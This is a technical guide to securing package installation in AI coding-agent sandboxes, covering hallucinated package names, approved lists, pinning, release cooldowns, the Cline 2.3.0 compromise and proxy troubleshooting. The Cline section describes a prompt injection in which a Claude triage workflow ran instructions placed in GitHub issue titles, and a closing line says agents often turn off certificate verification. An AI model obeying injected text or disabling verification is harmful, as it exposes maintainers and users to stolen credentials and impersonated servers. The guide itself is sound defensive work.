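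*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a larger campaign in August, in which nearly 800 malicious npm packages appeared in 48 hours. A model could plausibly have invented the names, but that doesn't prove any model had suggested them.

### What each check catches

The table shows how three simple checks would treat five packages. It assumes that nobody has put any of them on the approved list.

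| Package that the program names | Lookup in the registry | Package at least 90 days old | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name that nobody has registered | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Invented name that an attacker registered last week | allows | refuses | refuses |
| `tabula`, when the program needs tabula-py | allows | allows | refuses |
| `@solana-launchpad/sdk` on 28 February 2026 | allows | allows | refuses |
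| Useful package that came out last week | allows | refuses | refuses |

None of these checks would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases, because LiteLLM is an established package that an operator could reasonably have approved.

#### Looking the name up

A lookup requests the package's page from the registry. A 404 error means no package has that name. Once an attacker registers the name, the same request succeeds, because it checks only that the package exists, not who published it or why. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that a list of existing packages has the same weakness if it updates from the registry, since it will soon include the attacker's package.

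A registry lookup would have rejected 2,257 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names in November 2026 and allowed the 25 that somebody had registered. But pip would also have failed to install those 2,257, because it sends the registry much the same request. A lookup therefore adds almost no security. It is still useful for finding a bad name before the program has run for an hour or the agent has built more code around it.

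Looking up a name also doesn't show whether the package is the intended one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a program that needs to extract tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, but a model may suggest `pip install tabula`, which installs an unrelated package that formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

#### Asking a model

An operator can have a model check the names, which takes few resources but is unreliable. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, three of four models distinguished real packages from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. When Llama 3.1 8B failed, Raj and Sahu passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. They expect a model from another family to do better but did not test one.

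Adding descriptions of real packages to the prompt works better as prevention. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, this kind of retrieval reduced the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Fewer programs will then fail, but a check outside the model must still catch the remaining invented packages.

#### Checking age, use and known malware

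A minimum age for packages works against squatters because they can register a name only after a model has invented it. All 25 registrations in Churilov's study were less than seven months old in November 2026, so a one-year minimum would have blocked them. It would also have blocked the PromptMink bait, which a 90-day minimum would have let through. But a year is a long time to wait for a useful new package, and no age limit would catch `tabula`.

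Download counts are weaker evidence. Lanyado's empty package would have passed a threshold of 10,000 downloads, and an attacker can raise the count with a script that downloads a package repeatedly. A very high threshold would be harder to reach this way, but it would exclude many specialised packages.

The registry also publishes details about maintainers and source code. Raj and Sahu found that a rule flagging any package with no listed maintainer or no GitHub link did as well as their trained classifier, but the test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model. Small genuine packages often lack these details, and an attacker can easily add a GitHub link.

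Another approach is to compare packages with a database of known malware, though this can't catch malware that nobody has found yet. Tools that do this usually wrap the package manager and block listed packages at installation. ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of `@validate-sdk/v2` since October 2025, so a tool that used its data could have blocked the installation in February. ReversingLabs has an interest in making this claim because it sells such tools, but the dates support it.

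#### Keeping a list of approved packages

With an approved list, the sandbox allows only packages that somebody has approved. This is the only one of the three checks in the table that stops all four unwanted packages, including the wrong `tabula` and the PromptMink bait.

Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists blunt and reactive because the lists need constant checking and updating. The objection is fair for a service that must run any program requested. It matters less for an operator who has already logged what the programs import, since those logs provide most of the list.

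The list of approved packages has to include transitive dependencies, and the operator should review those too, because someone who examined only `@solana-launchpad/sdk` would have found no malware. The operator can enforce the list with a mirror that serves only those packages, since an agent can ignore a list in its prompt.

The check should put package names in the registry's standard form before comparing them, or it may reject an approved package because of a capital letter. It should also translate import names into package names using a table that a person has reviewed. The table should map `import tabula` to tabula-py, even though a package called tabula exists. Raj and Sahu's detector used its table only when the lookup failed, to stop attackers from exploiting the table. With a reviewed table and an approved list, the operator can translate the name first, since the result still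 has to be on the list.

#### Asking a person

Human approval is a weak check if the person sees too little information to judge the package. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a project's instructions to run a package that did not exist, so npx returned a 404 error. If somebody had registered the name, npx would have shown the name and version and asked whether to proceed. Eriksen admits the answer would have been yes, because nothing in that prompt distinguishes malware from a real tool.

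A better package request would show when the package first appeared, who publishes it, where its source code is, what else it installs and why the program needs it. The reviewer should find the project's official website independently and see which package it recommends, because attackers can write convincing documentation for their own package.

The operator can keep approval requests rare by requiring approval only once per package, when it joins the approved list, instead of at every installation. A developer who runs an agent on a personal machine may not want to maintain a list. In that case, a minimum package age and informative approval requests are a reasonable substitute.

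#### Where the check runs

*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that catches mistakes early by checking a dependency when the agent writes it into the manifest, before any install command runs. But an agent can also install packages without a manifest, for example with `npx react-codeshift`, which would bypass the check. A check at the mirror would cover every request that reaches it, whichever command the agent used.

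The operator also has to control which registry the sandbox uses. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents are much better at noticing bad package names than bad sources. An approved name doesn't help if the agent downloads the package from an attacker's server, so the network rules should block every package source except the mirror.

With a mirror in place, the operator can handle refusals in a fixed order. A script first translates the name and checks the approved list. If the package isn't there, the script looks it up in the public registry. A name that doesn't exist doesn't need review, because the program has to use something else. Only packages that exist but aren't approved go to a reviewer. In Churilov's data, this would have removed about 99% of the invented names from the reviewer's queue and left the registered ones, the ones that could do harm.

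## Pinning versions and limiting what runs at installation

An approved list controls which packages a sandbox installs, but a package that was safe when approved can later have a malicious release, as LiteLLM did. The operator can therefore also pin package versions and restrict what a package can do during installation.

### Eight hours of Cline 2.3.0

Cline is a coding agent whose command-line version people install from npm. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The attacker had changed only `package.json`, raising the version number and adding an install script, `npm install -g openclaw@latest`. The script installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users hadn't asked for.

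Cline's developers published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. By then npm had recorded roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity.

The theft began with a workflow in which Claude sorted Cline's incoming GitHub issues with access to a command line. Anyone could put instructions in an issue title and have Claude run them. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use this to plant files in a cache that Cline's release process later loaded. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after which the developers removed the workflow. They also tried to revoke the npm token but deleted the wrong one, so the exposed token worked for another eight days.

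The harm was probably small, though the same line of the script could have installed anything. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs with broad permissions and can stay on a machine as a background service, but The Hacker News quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs as noting that the script didn't start that service.

### Six controls

#### An exact pin

By default, npm writes a version range into the manifest when somebody adds a package. For example, `^1.2.3` accepts 1.2.3 and later versions below 2.0.0. The `save-exact` setting makes npm write the exact version instead, according to npm's *Config* (undated, for npm 12). Python manifests use `==` to pin an exact version.

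A sandbox that pinned Cline to 2.2.3 would never have requested 2.3.0. But a pin can also keep a bad version in use. Cline's developers deprecated 2.3.0, and npm still installs deprecated versions, with a warning. A project that pinned 2.3.0 that morning could have kept installing it.

#### A lock file

A lock file also pins every transitive dependency. These files get long quickly. When Willison ran `pip lock` in pip 26.1 on two packages, Datasette and LLM, it produced a 519-line file.

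The operator also has to use an install command that uses the lock file without changing it. `npm ci` installs exactly what the file lists and stops if the file doesn't match the manifest, while `npm install` may update the file. `uv sync --locked` and `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` are the strict commands for uv and pnpm, another JavaScript package manager.

Strict installation fails if an agent adds a package to the manifest without updating the lock file. If the agent is allowed to update the lock file, the installer uses the newest versions of the new package and its dependencies available that day.

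npm also ignores the ordinary lock file of a package that somebody else installs. Cline's developers may lock their own dependencies, but `npm install -g cline` resolves them again on the user's machine. An operator who wants the whole set fixed can make Cline a dependency of a small project with its own lock file.

#### Hash checking

pip already compares each download with the hash in the registry's listing, which catches damaged files. If an attacker controls the registry or a mirror, though, the listing may be false too. A hash in the operator's lock file dates from an earlier installation, so the package manager will notice that the file has changed.

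uv, npm and pnpm check the hashes in their lock files automatically. In pip, `--require-hashes` refuses any package without a recorded hash, including transitive dependencies. One missing entry therefore stops the whole installation.

Checking hashes also protects against files added to a Python package version after the operator has pinned it. A version on PyPI can have dozens of files, and someone with a stolen token could add another, which pip might then prefer. PyPI has reduced this risk by closing releases to new files after fourteen days, according to Robert in *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*. Hash checking does not help if the release was already malicious when the operator created the lock file.

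#### A minimum release age

A minimum release age makes the package manager ignore versions published too recently. It applies to each version, so it also holds back new releases of old packages. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), first published in March and updated since, lists the settings for each tool. npm counts the age in days and pnpm counts it in minutes, so a value of 7 means a week in npm but seven minutes in pnpm.

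pnpm has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, Robert reports, while npm leaves the setting off. pip and uv accept either a fixed date or a duration. A fixed date makes an installation repeatable, because the package manager will ignore later releases even six months from now. A duration moves forward with the calendar and always excludes the newest releases.

If every suitable version is too recent, npm stops with an error. The wait can also delay a security fix. `npm audit fix`, which replaces versions with known vulnerabilities, keeps the vulnerable version if the fixed version is too new, and exits with an error code. The operator can exempt a package by name, but the wait still applies to its dependencies.

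The package manager needs the registry's publication times to do any of this, so a mirror must pass them on. npm includes them only in a package's full record, which can be several megabytes for a popular package, so installations will take somewhat longer.

#### Refusal of install scripts

npm ran dependencies' install scripts automatically until version 12, which came out in July 2026. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm now runs these scripts only for approved packages. It also blocks a less visible route, in which npm compiled any package with a `binding.gyp` file even if the package listed no script. The new default would have stopped Cline's extra line from running. pnpm made the same change in January 2025.

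Packages that compile code for the machine can stop working. The installation may succeed, but the program then fails when it tries to load the missing file. The operator can run `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` to list the packages whose scripts are awaiting approval, and approve the necessary ones. A denial covers every version of a package, but an approval covers only one by default, so a later release needs a new approval.

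npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or a web address. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) gives the reason for the Git rule. A Git dependency can include a settings file that changes which program npm runs as `git`, so it could execute code even when the user had turned scripts off. The rule on web addresses exempts files on the registry's own host. If a mirror lists packages on one host and stores the files on another, installations will fail until the operator changes a setting.

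A sandbox gets these defaults only if it has npm 12, and many images don't. For example, Anthropic preinstalls Node.js 20, 21 and 22 in Claude Code's cloud sessions, and Node.js 22 originally came with npm 10. The operator can check the version with `npm --version`. On older versions, `ignore-scripts=true` has a similar effect but also blocks the project's own install scripts. Platform One's *How to Mitigate Risk Associated With Node.js Dependencies*, written for US defence software projects, recommends that setting, along with a one-day minimum age and no Git dependencies.

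makandra's *Baseline npm security* warns that npx bypasses a project's settings, so the operator should repeat them in the user's own `.npmrc` file. An agent can still override them with command-line options, which take priority in npm. The settings therefore protect against accidents and inattentive agents, but to enforce a version rule, the operator has to apply it in the mirror, where the agent can't change it.

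#### Prebuilt files only

pip has no list of approved scripts, but it runs a package author's code only when it has to build a source archive. `pip install --only-binary :all:` refuses source archives, and uv has `--no-build`.

If pip can install only wheels, it can't install packages that exist only as source. Installation can also fail on a new Python version or an unusual processor if nobody has built a wheel for it yet. Sometimes pip instead chooses an older version of the package that has a suitable wheel, and the program then runs with a version the operator didn't expect.

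A wheel can still contain malicious code that runs later. Neither of the malicious LiteLLM releases needed a build step to run its code.

#### Settings in four package managers

The table lists the main setting for each control.

| Control | pip | uv | npm | pnpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pin | `==` in the manifest | `==` in the manifest | `save-exact` | `--save-exact` |
| Lock file | `pip lock` | `uv sync --locked` | `npm ci` | `--frozen-lockfile` |
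| Hash checking | `--require-hashes` | automatic with a lock file | automatic with a lock file | automatic with a lock file |
| Minimum release age | `--uploaded-prior-to` (durations since 26.1) | `--exclude-newer` (durations since 0.9.17) | `min-release-age` (since 11.10.0) | `minimumReleaseAge` (since 10.16) |
| No install scripts | covered by the next row | covered by the next row | default since version 12 | default since January 2025 |
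| Prebuilt files only | `--only-binary :all:` | `--no-build` | no equivalent | no equivalent |

Blocking code from running at installation removes a route that attackers have used heavily. Socket, a security company, reports that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. Some attackers have already responded by moving their code into the program itself.

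### How many sessions a bad release reaches

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 sessions a day, evenly spaced, and every session needs a package whose newest version is malicious for eight hours, as Cline's was.

If each session installs the latest version, about 333 sessions fetch the bad one (1,000 × 8/24).

Now suppose the sessions start from a snapshot that already has the package installed, and the operator rebuilds it once a week at a time unrelated to the attack. The chance that the rebuild falls within the eight hours is 8/168, or 4.8%. If it does, up to 7,000 sessions start with the bad version before the next rebuild. The expected number is again 333 (7,000 × 8/168), but the standard deviation is about 1,490 sessions, because an attack usually affects no sessions but occasionally affects thousands.

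| Arrangement | Chance that any session gets the bad version | Expected sessions | Sessions affected if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version in every session | practically certain | 333 | 333 |
| One snapshot, rebuilt weekly | 4.8% | 333 | up to 7,000 |
| Ten snapshots, each serving a tenth of the sessions | 39% | 333 | up to 700 per bad snapshot |
| Minimum release age of one day | 0% | 0 | none |
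| Pin to an earlier version | 0% | 0 | none |

(The third row assumes that the ten rebuilds happen at independent times.)

The choice between the first two arrangements depends on what an attacker could steal from each session. If all the sessions hold the same password, one theft does as much harm as a thousand, and the snapshot is much safer. If each session holds a different customer's data, the rare event with 7,000 victims may ruin the company.

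A quick response helps more with a snapshot. If the operator hears about the attack and replaces a bad snapshot within a day, at most 1,000 sessions inherit it, and the expected number falls to 48. If nobody replaces the snapshot, it keeps the bad version even after the registry has removed that version.

Claude Code's cloud sessions allow both arrangements. Packages installed by a setup script follow the second row of the table, because Anthropic reuses its saved copy for about a week. Editing the list of permitted hosts also triggers a rebuild, so an unrelated edit could bring in a bad release if one is available at the time. A session-start hook is a command that runs whenever a session starts or resumes. Packages it installs follow the first row unless the project has a lock file.

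### A package that turned malicious after a month

A one-day wait would have been enough for Cline because the bad version was available for only eight hours. Eriksen, in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, describes a slower attack. The npm package codexui-android, a web interface for OpenAI's Codex, worked as advertised and had about 27,000 downloads a week. It was clean for about a month, but every version released over roughly the next month stole login tokens.

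Each time the program started, the code read the file in which Codex stores its credentials and sent the contents to an address that began with `sentry`, like the one used for the package's legitimate error reports. One of the stolen tokens never expires. The publisher never put this code in the public GitHub repository, so someone reviewing the source there would not have found it.

If the same 1,000 sessions a day had installed the newest version during those 30 days, all 30,000 would have received the malicious code. A seven-day minimum age would have kept sessions on clean versions for the first week, leaving 23,000 affected. A 14-day minimum would have left 16,000.

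The wait helps least when somebody updates late. A user who updated three weeks late would have found malicious versions already old enough to pass a seven-day rule. Pinning a version from the first month would have prevented the theft, but a user who discovered the package in the second month would probably have pinned a malicious version. Refusing install scripts wouldn't have helped, because the malicious code ran at start-up.

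An Android app by the same publisher installed `codexui-android@latest` instead of a pinned version, so it fetched whatever the publisher had most recently released. In a sandbox, the better defences against such a package are a network allowlist that excludes the attacker's server and an environment with no credentials worth stealing.

### How long to wait

William Woodruff's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (November 2025) made the best-known case for waiting before installing new releases. Woodruff estimated how long each of ten supply-chain attacks could do damage before someone caught it. For eight of them, that was less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of the attacks. A 14-day wait would have blocked all but one.

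One of the ten was the August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript projects. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider puts its window at four to five hours. The window was also short in a later attack, in March 2026, when attackers released malicious versions of axios, a widely used library for web requests, and npm removed them within hours. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* estimates that even a one-day wait would have blocked them.

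insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, objects that these figures come from a world in which attackers expect people to update quickly. If most people waited a week, attackers could write code that stays quiet for longer. They could also report a fake vulnerability in the older version, so that users skip the wait to get the "fix". insanitybit would put more effort into sandboxing package installation and protecting publishers' credentials.

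Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects to cooldowns on moral grounds, arguing that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the bad ones first and suffer for it.

The objection has some force, but monitoring and scanning can also detect attacks without relying on victims. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged Cline 2.3.0 after 14 minutes, partly because a user account had published it instead of the usual automated process. Scanners can examine a new release without anyone installing it for real work, and a waiting period gives them time to do so. Scanners are less likely to catch a package like codexui-android, which attracted little suspicion for a month.

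Woodruff's sample is also small and consists of famous attacks, and attacks on popular packages probably get caught faster than others. In an older study, malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. A week is a sensible setting for well-known packages, which many people watch. It gives much less assurance about an obscure package, which may need a review of its published files.

### What a valid signature shows

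Some packages come with a provenance attestation, a signed record that links the published files to the source repository and the automated build that produced them. `npm audit signatures` checks these records. Likhith reports that Cline's earlier releases had an attestation and 2.3.0 did not, which was a warning sign of the attack.

Rizwan lists attestations among the improvements that Cline made after the attack, which seems to contradict this. Both accounts could be right if Cline had already published through its automated build but had left an old token valid. Plate advises package maintainers to disable such tokens, and users to watch for attestations that suddenly disappear.

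An attack in May 2026 showed why the presence of a signature is weaker evidence. Nx Console is an extension for the code editor VS Code with more than 2.2 million installations. A malicious version, 18.95.0, was available for 11 minutes on 18 May and ran as soon as a developer opened a workspace. It collected passwords and tokens, including those for npm and GitHub. According to The Hacker News, StepSecurity found that the malware could also obtain signing certificates and generate provenance records. With stolen npm tokens, the attackers could have published malicious packages with valid signatures. (The finding concerns what the code was able to do, and doesn't prove that such packages appeared.)

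Cline came close to a similar failure, because the poisoned cache could have let an attacker run commands inside the real release process. If the attacker had published from there, the package would presumably have carried a genuine attestation.

The system that decides who may publish a package can also have flaws. npm's trusted publishing lets a project's automated build release packages without a stored token. Bloom Security found that npm identified the project by its repository's name instead of its permanent ID. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that this exposed more than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million combined downloads. An attacker who obtained an abandoned repository name could presumably have published as the original project without stealing credentials. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after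 Bloom reported it.

A valid attestation shows which build process produced a package, but an attacker may have controlled that process. An operator can reasonably refuse a release that lacks an attestation when earlier releases had one, but a valid attestation isn't a good reason to skip the waiting period.

npm is also adding a human step. Under staged publishing, available since May 2026, a release becomes public only after somebody approves it with a second login factor. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces that tokens that bypass this factor will lose the right to publish directly around January 2027. Until then, staged publishing is optional, and an operator can't assume that a person approved a given release.

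### The case against pinning

Pinning a package's version blocks fixes as well as malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured this drawback on npm and also found that pinning direct dependencies did little to reduce the risk of malicious updates.

For each of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, the researchers made a second manifest that pinned every direct dependency. They used an npm option that ignores releases after a given date to work out what both manifests would have installed at five points between September 2022 and September 2023. At each point they counted, among other things, the floating dependencies (those that a new release can change automatically) and the packages with known vulnerabilities.

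Pinning reduced the average number of floating dependencies only from 432 to 428. The typical GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and developers can pin only the direct ones in the manifest. Meanwhile, the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 6.0 to 8.8.

The effect depended on the size of the project. In a regression that allowed for differences between projects, pinning changed the natural logarithm of the floating count (plus one) by

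−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n),

where n is the number of packages in the whole dependency tree. For a tree of 20 packages, that is a reduction of about 23%. For 100 packages it is about 12%, and for 1,000 packages it is an increase of about 6%. He and colleagues put the crossover at 498 packages, a size that 26% of the GitHub projects reached.

Pinning can increase the number of packages installed, because npm resolves version conflicts by installing more than one copy of a package. Suppose a project accepts any version of package A from 1.2.0 up to 2.0.0, and another of its dependencies needs at least 1.3.0. Version 1.3.0 suits both, so npm installs one copy. If the project pins A to 1.2.0, npm has to install that version for the project and a newer one for the other dependency. Each copy can bring its own floating dependencies. pip can't install two versions of a package side by side, so the same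 pin would make a Python installation fail.

These results overstate the downside of pinning for an operator who keeps the pins up to date. He and colleagues pinned each package to the lowest version its manifest allowed, which could already be old, and assumed nobody changed the pins when new releases came out. They also counted possible entry points for attacks rather than actual attacks, and treated every package as an equally likely target.

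Despite the paper's title, He and colleagues advise application developers to commit a lock file, which also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies. About 44% of the GitHub projects had done so. A lock file suits a sandbox image well because nobody else installs the image as a dependency, which makes it an application in this sense.

He et al. also simulated what would happen if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pinned and reviewed their dependencies. The average reach of an attack fell by 30%, or by 76% if npm let those packages pass all their locked dependency versions on to users. An individual operator can't arrange this, but the results suggest that much of the risk depends on what package maintainers do.

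### Keeping locked versions up to date

A lock file covers only the packages the operator expected, and agents choose different packages from run to run. Adebayo reports Bloom Security data in which a single agent directly installed between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day. If the sandbox lets agents install packages outside the lock file, a minimum release age and a ban on install scripts give those installations some protection.

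For the image, the operator can create a new lock file regularly, perhaps monthly, with a seven-day minimum age for package versions. The operator then builds a new snapshot from that file and keeps the old one in case programs stop working. Because the lock file fixes the versions, the snapshot's weekly rebuild installs the same ones whenever it runs.

Security fixes need to be installed sooner than other updates. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days before proposing ordinary updates, but it proposes security updates immediately. An operator can follow the same rule and have a person check that the vulnerability is real, in case an attacker invented it to avoid the wait. That person should also compare the new release with the old one. For Cline 2.3.0, the comparison would have shown one added install script and a new version number.

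After accepting a fix, the operator should rebuild the snapshot immediately. Otherwise new sessions could keep starting with the vulnerable version for up to a week.

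## Finding why an import, install or download failed

An allowlist, a version pin or a ban on source builds will sometimes stop a harmless program. The operator then has to find out which of them caused the failure, or whether the program would have failed anywhere. The error message helps, but it often describes a later effect of the problem, and different causes can produce the same message.

### From the program outward

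A request for a package starts in the program and passes through the interpreter, the package manager and the egress proxy before it reaches the registry. Checking in that order makes sense because the first checks take seconds and don't require any logs.

1. Read the first error in the output, since later ones often follow from it.
2. Find out which Python ran the program by printing `sys.executable`, then ask that same Python about the package with `python -m pip show pandas`.
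3. If pandas is there, find out which file Python would load. `importlib.util.find_spec("pandas").origin` gives the path without running the package.
4. If pandas isn't there, install it by hand with `python -m pip install -v pandas` and see which address pip tries.
5. If the download fails, request the same address with `curl -v`. This separates a problem with pip from a problem with the connection.
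6. Look for the request in the proxy's log.
7. If the proxy let the request through, look at the registry.

The operator should run these commands in the sandbox, as the same user and at the same stage as the program that failed. In *Codex unable to access java maven repository*, a user of OpenAI's Codex cloud describes a proxy fix that worked in the terminal for setting up an environment but failed when the environment started for a real task.

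| Cause | Typical message | Confirming check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package is absent | `No module named 'pandas'` | `python -m pip show pandas` finds nothing | Install it or add it to the image |
| Package belongs to another interpreter | The same, though pip prints `Requirement already satisfied` | `pip --version` shows a different Python from `sys.executable` | Install with `python -m pip` |
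| Import name used as a package name | `No matching distribution found for cv2` | A reviewed name table gives opencv-python | Install the right package |
| Incompatible version | `cannot import name ...` | `python -m pip check`, or the library's release notes | Change the version or the code |
| Missing system library | `libGL.so.1: cannot open shared object file` | `ldd` on the package's `.so` file prints `not found` | Add the library to the image |
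| No prebuilt file and no compiler | `command 'gcc' failed` | `pip download --only-binary :all:` finds no file | Use a version with a wheel, or build one elsewhere |
| Proxy refuses the host | `CONNECT tunnel failed, response 403` | The proxy's log has a refusal | Allow the host, or do without it |
| Tool ignores the proxy settings | `UnknownHostException` or `Network is unreachable` | curl reaches the same address | Use the tool's own proxy settings |
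| Tool rejects the proxy's certificate | `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` | `curl -v` shows the proxy as the certificate's issuer | Add the certificate to the tool's trusted list |
| Memory ran out | `Killed`, exit code 137 | The `oom_kill` count in the container's `memory.events` file rose | Process less at once, or raise the limit |
| Disk is full | `No space left on device` | `df -h`, then `df -i` | Delete caches or choose a smaller package |
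| Time ran out | Often none | The run lasted exactly as long as the limit | Install beforehand, or raise the limit |

### Names, interpreters and versions

pip's last line is a poor guide. "No matching distribution found" appears when a package doesn't exist, but it can also appear when pip can't reach the registry, when a minimum release age excludes every version, or when pip may use only wheels and there are none. The lines above it usually settle the matter. If pip lists the versions it found, the name is right and some rule excluded them. If it printed several warnings that begin with "Retrying", it probably never got an answer from the registry.

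A dotted name in a `ModuleNotFoundError` can indicate a version problem. For example, `No module named 'langchain.document_loaders'` usually means that the installed version of LangChain no longer has that module. The only install that would help is an older LangChain, and updating the import path is normally better.

Sometimes the model has named its own file after the library. If the program's file is `pandas.py`, then `import pandas` loads the program itself, and Python reports a "partially initialized module". The path from step 3 shows this, and renaming the file fixes it.

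Other languages have the interpreter problem too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's cloud sessions used Node.js 22 by default in November 2026. If an agent switches to version 20, packages with compiled parts built for 22 may no longer load. The error message includes `NODE_MODULE_VERSION`, and running `npm rebuild` usually fixes the problem.

### Files that don't suit the machine

A missing system library tends to look like a broken Python package because the error comes from an import line. `ldd` lists the libraries that a compiled file needs and marks the ones it can't find. It doesn't list libraries that a package opens by name while running, as pyzbar does with libzbar0, so identifying those depends on the package's own error message. Another fix for a missing libGL is to use opencv-python-headless, which leaves out the window-opening functions that a sandbox without a screen doesn't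 need.

Prebuilt files cause problems when the developer's machine differs from the sandbox. Claude Code's cloud machines run Ubuntu 24.04 on x86_64, so a developer who copies compiled packages into the project from an ARM-based Apple laptop will get an error such as `invalid ELF header`. The operator should delete the copied files and reinstall the packages inside the sandbox. Small images based on Alpine Linux also often cause problems because they use a different C library and need different wheels. `pip debug --verbose` lists the kinds of wheel that a given Python accepts.

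When pip builds a package from source, it first creates a temporary environment and downloads the build tools into it. In a sandbox without a package source, the error may be that pip can't find setuptools, even though setuptools is installed and the operator asked for a different package. Adding a compiler wouldn't help. It is simpler to build the wheel on a machine with network access and put it in the image or the mirror.

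A toolchain can be missing even when the network rules allow access to its packages. As of July 2026, Anthropic's default allowlist for cloud sessions includes three hosts of the NuGet registry, which serves packages for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. But the .NET SDK, which contains the compiler and the `dotnet` command, isn't installed. An agent that runs `dotnet restore` to fetch a project's packages gets "command not found", and changing the network rules won't fix the error. Anthropic recommends installing the SDK with a setup script. An operator can look for missing tools in advance by running `check-tools`, which prints the versions of most preinstalled tools.

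### A name-resolution error caused by a proxy setting

By early January 2026, a user called smh had reported a more misleading failure in a GitHub issue titled *Claude Code on the Web*. The project used the Gradle wrapper, a small Java program that downloads the right version of the build tool Gradle before a build. The wrapper failed with the error `java.net.UnknownHostException: services.gradle.org`.

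Read literally, this means that nothing could find an address for that host. A misspelled host name, a broken name server or the allowlist could cause that. But the host name was correct, smh had chosen Full network access, which permits every domain, and curl could connect to outside hosts.

A program that uses a proxy doesn't need to look up `services.gradle.org`. It requests a connection to that host through the proxy, which looks up the name. In this sandbox, the variable `https_proxy` held the proxy's address. curl reads that variable, but smh found that Java's `HttpURLConnection`, which the wrapper uses, does not. The wrapper therefore tried to look up the host's address itself, and a sandbox whose only exit is a proxy often has no name server for public hosts.

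An operator can test this explanation with two commands. `curl -I https://services.gradle.org` should succeed. `curl --noproxy '*' -I https://services.gradle.org` makes curl ignore the proxy too, and should fail with "Could not resolve host". If both happen, the proxy works and Java isn't using it.

The remedy is to give Java the proxy's address in its own settings. Gradle's *Accessing the web through a proxy* puts these in a file called `gradle.properties`, with separate entries for the host and port and, where needed, a user name and password. The setting for hosts that should bypass the proxy is easy to get wrong because it is called `http.nonProxyHosts` even for HTTPS. Gradle adds a comment that this is not a typo.

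The same error occurred in Launchpad, a build service for Linux software, according to *Remote build fails to resolve 'services.gradle.org'*. The user there solved it with a short shell script that extracted the host and port from `https_proxy` and passed them to Gradle. The script could fail in another sandbox because it splits the address at its colons. If the address begins with a user name and password, the script uses the user name as the host. The proxy address in Claude Code's cloud sessions contained a credential in November 2025, according to *Remote cache does not respect `HTTPS_PROXY`* (2025). Java also refuses by default to use Basic authentication when it opens an HTTPS connection through a proxy, so the operator may have to relax that setting as well.

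### Other tools that have trouble with proxies

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and can also install packages, is preinstalled in Claude Code's cloud sessions. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that Bun has known problems fetching packages through the sessions' security proxy, but didn't explain them. Widening the allowlist doesn't help, because Bun normally fetches from the same registry as npm. If `npm install` succeeds in the same folder, the operator can install with npm and still run the program with Bun. But npm doesn't read Bun's lock file, so it may install different versions from the ones listed there unless the project also has an npm lock file.

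Node.js has long ignored the proxy variables by default, which can cause misleading errors. In *Cursor CLI Agent Fails Behind Corporate Proxy on RHEL*, the coding tool Cursor reported a user's valid API key as invalid. Its built-in Node.js had not used the proxy, so it presumably never reached the server that checks keys. In *Codex internet access not working*, `npm ci` worked during setup, but a Node.js program later failed with `ENETUNREACH` (no route to the host). The user suspected a bug in the allowlist, but it is equally possible that npm used the proxy and Node's own `fetch` did not. A curl request to the same host would have helped to tell which explanation was right. Recent versions of Node.js use the proxy if the operator sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`.

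A tool may use the proxy for one job but not another. The build tool Bazel can download dependencies through `HTTPS_PROXY`, but the 2025 report found that Bazel's remote cache, which stores earlier build results, ignores that variable and needs a separate option.

A proxy that decrypts traffic causes a different problem with its certificate, because many tools keep their own list of trusted certificates. Recent versions of pip use the operating system's list, while the Python library requests uses a list that comes with a package, so `pip install` may work in a sandbox where a program that uses requests fails. The variable `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` points requests to another list, and `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` adds certificates for Node.js. These variables may have no effect if the operator sets them in the wrong place. In July 2026, for example, Claude Code's cloud sessions ignored `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`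 if it was set in the project's settings file, and recorded this only in a debug log.

Agents often get past certificate errors by turning off certificate verification. This is a bad habit because the program will then accept a server that impersonates the registry.

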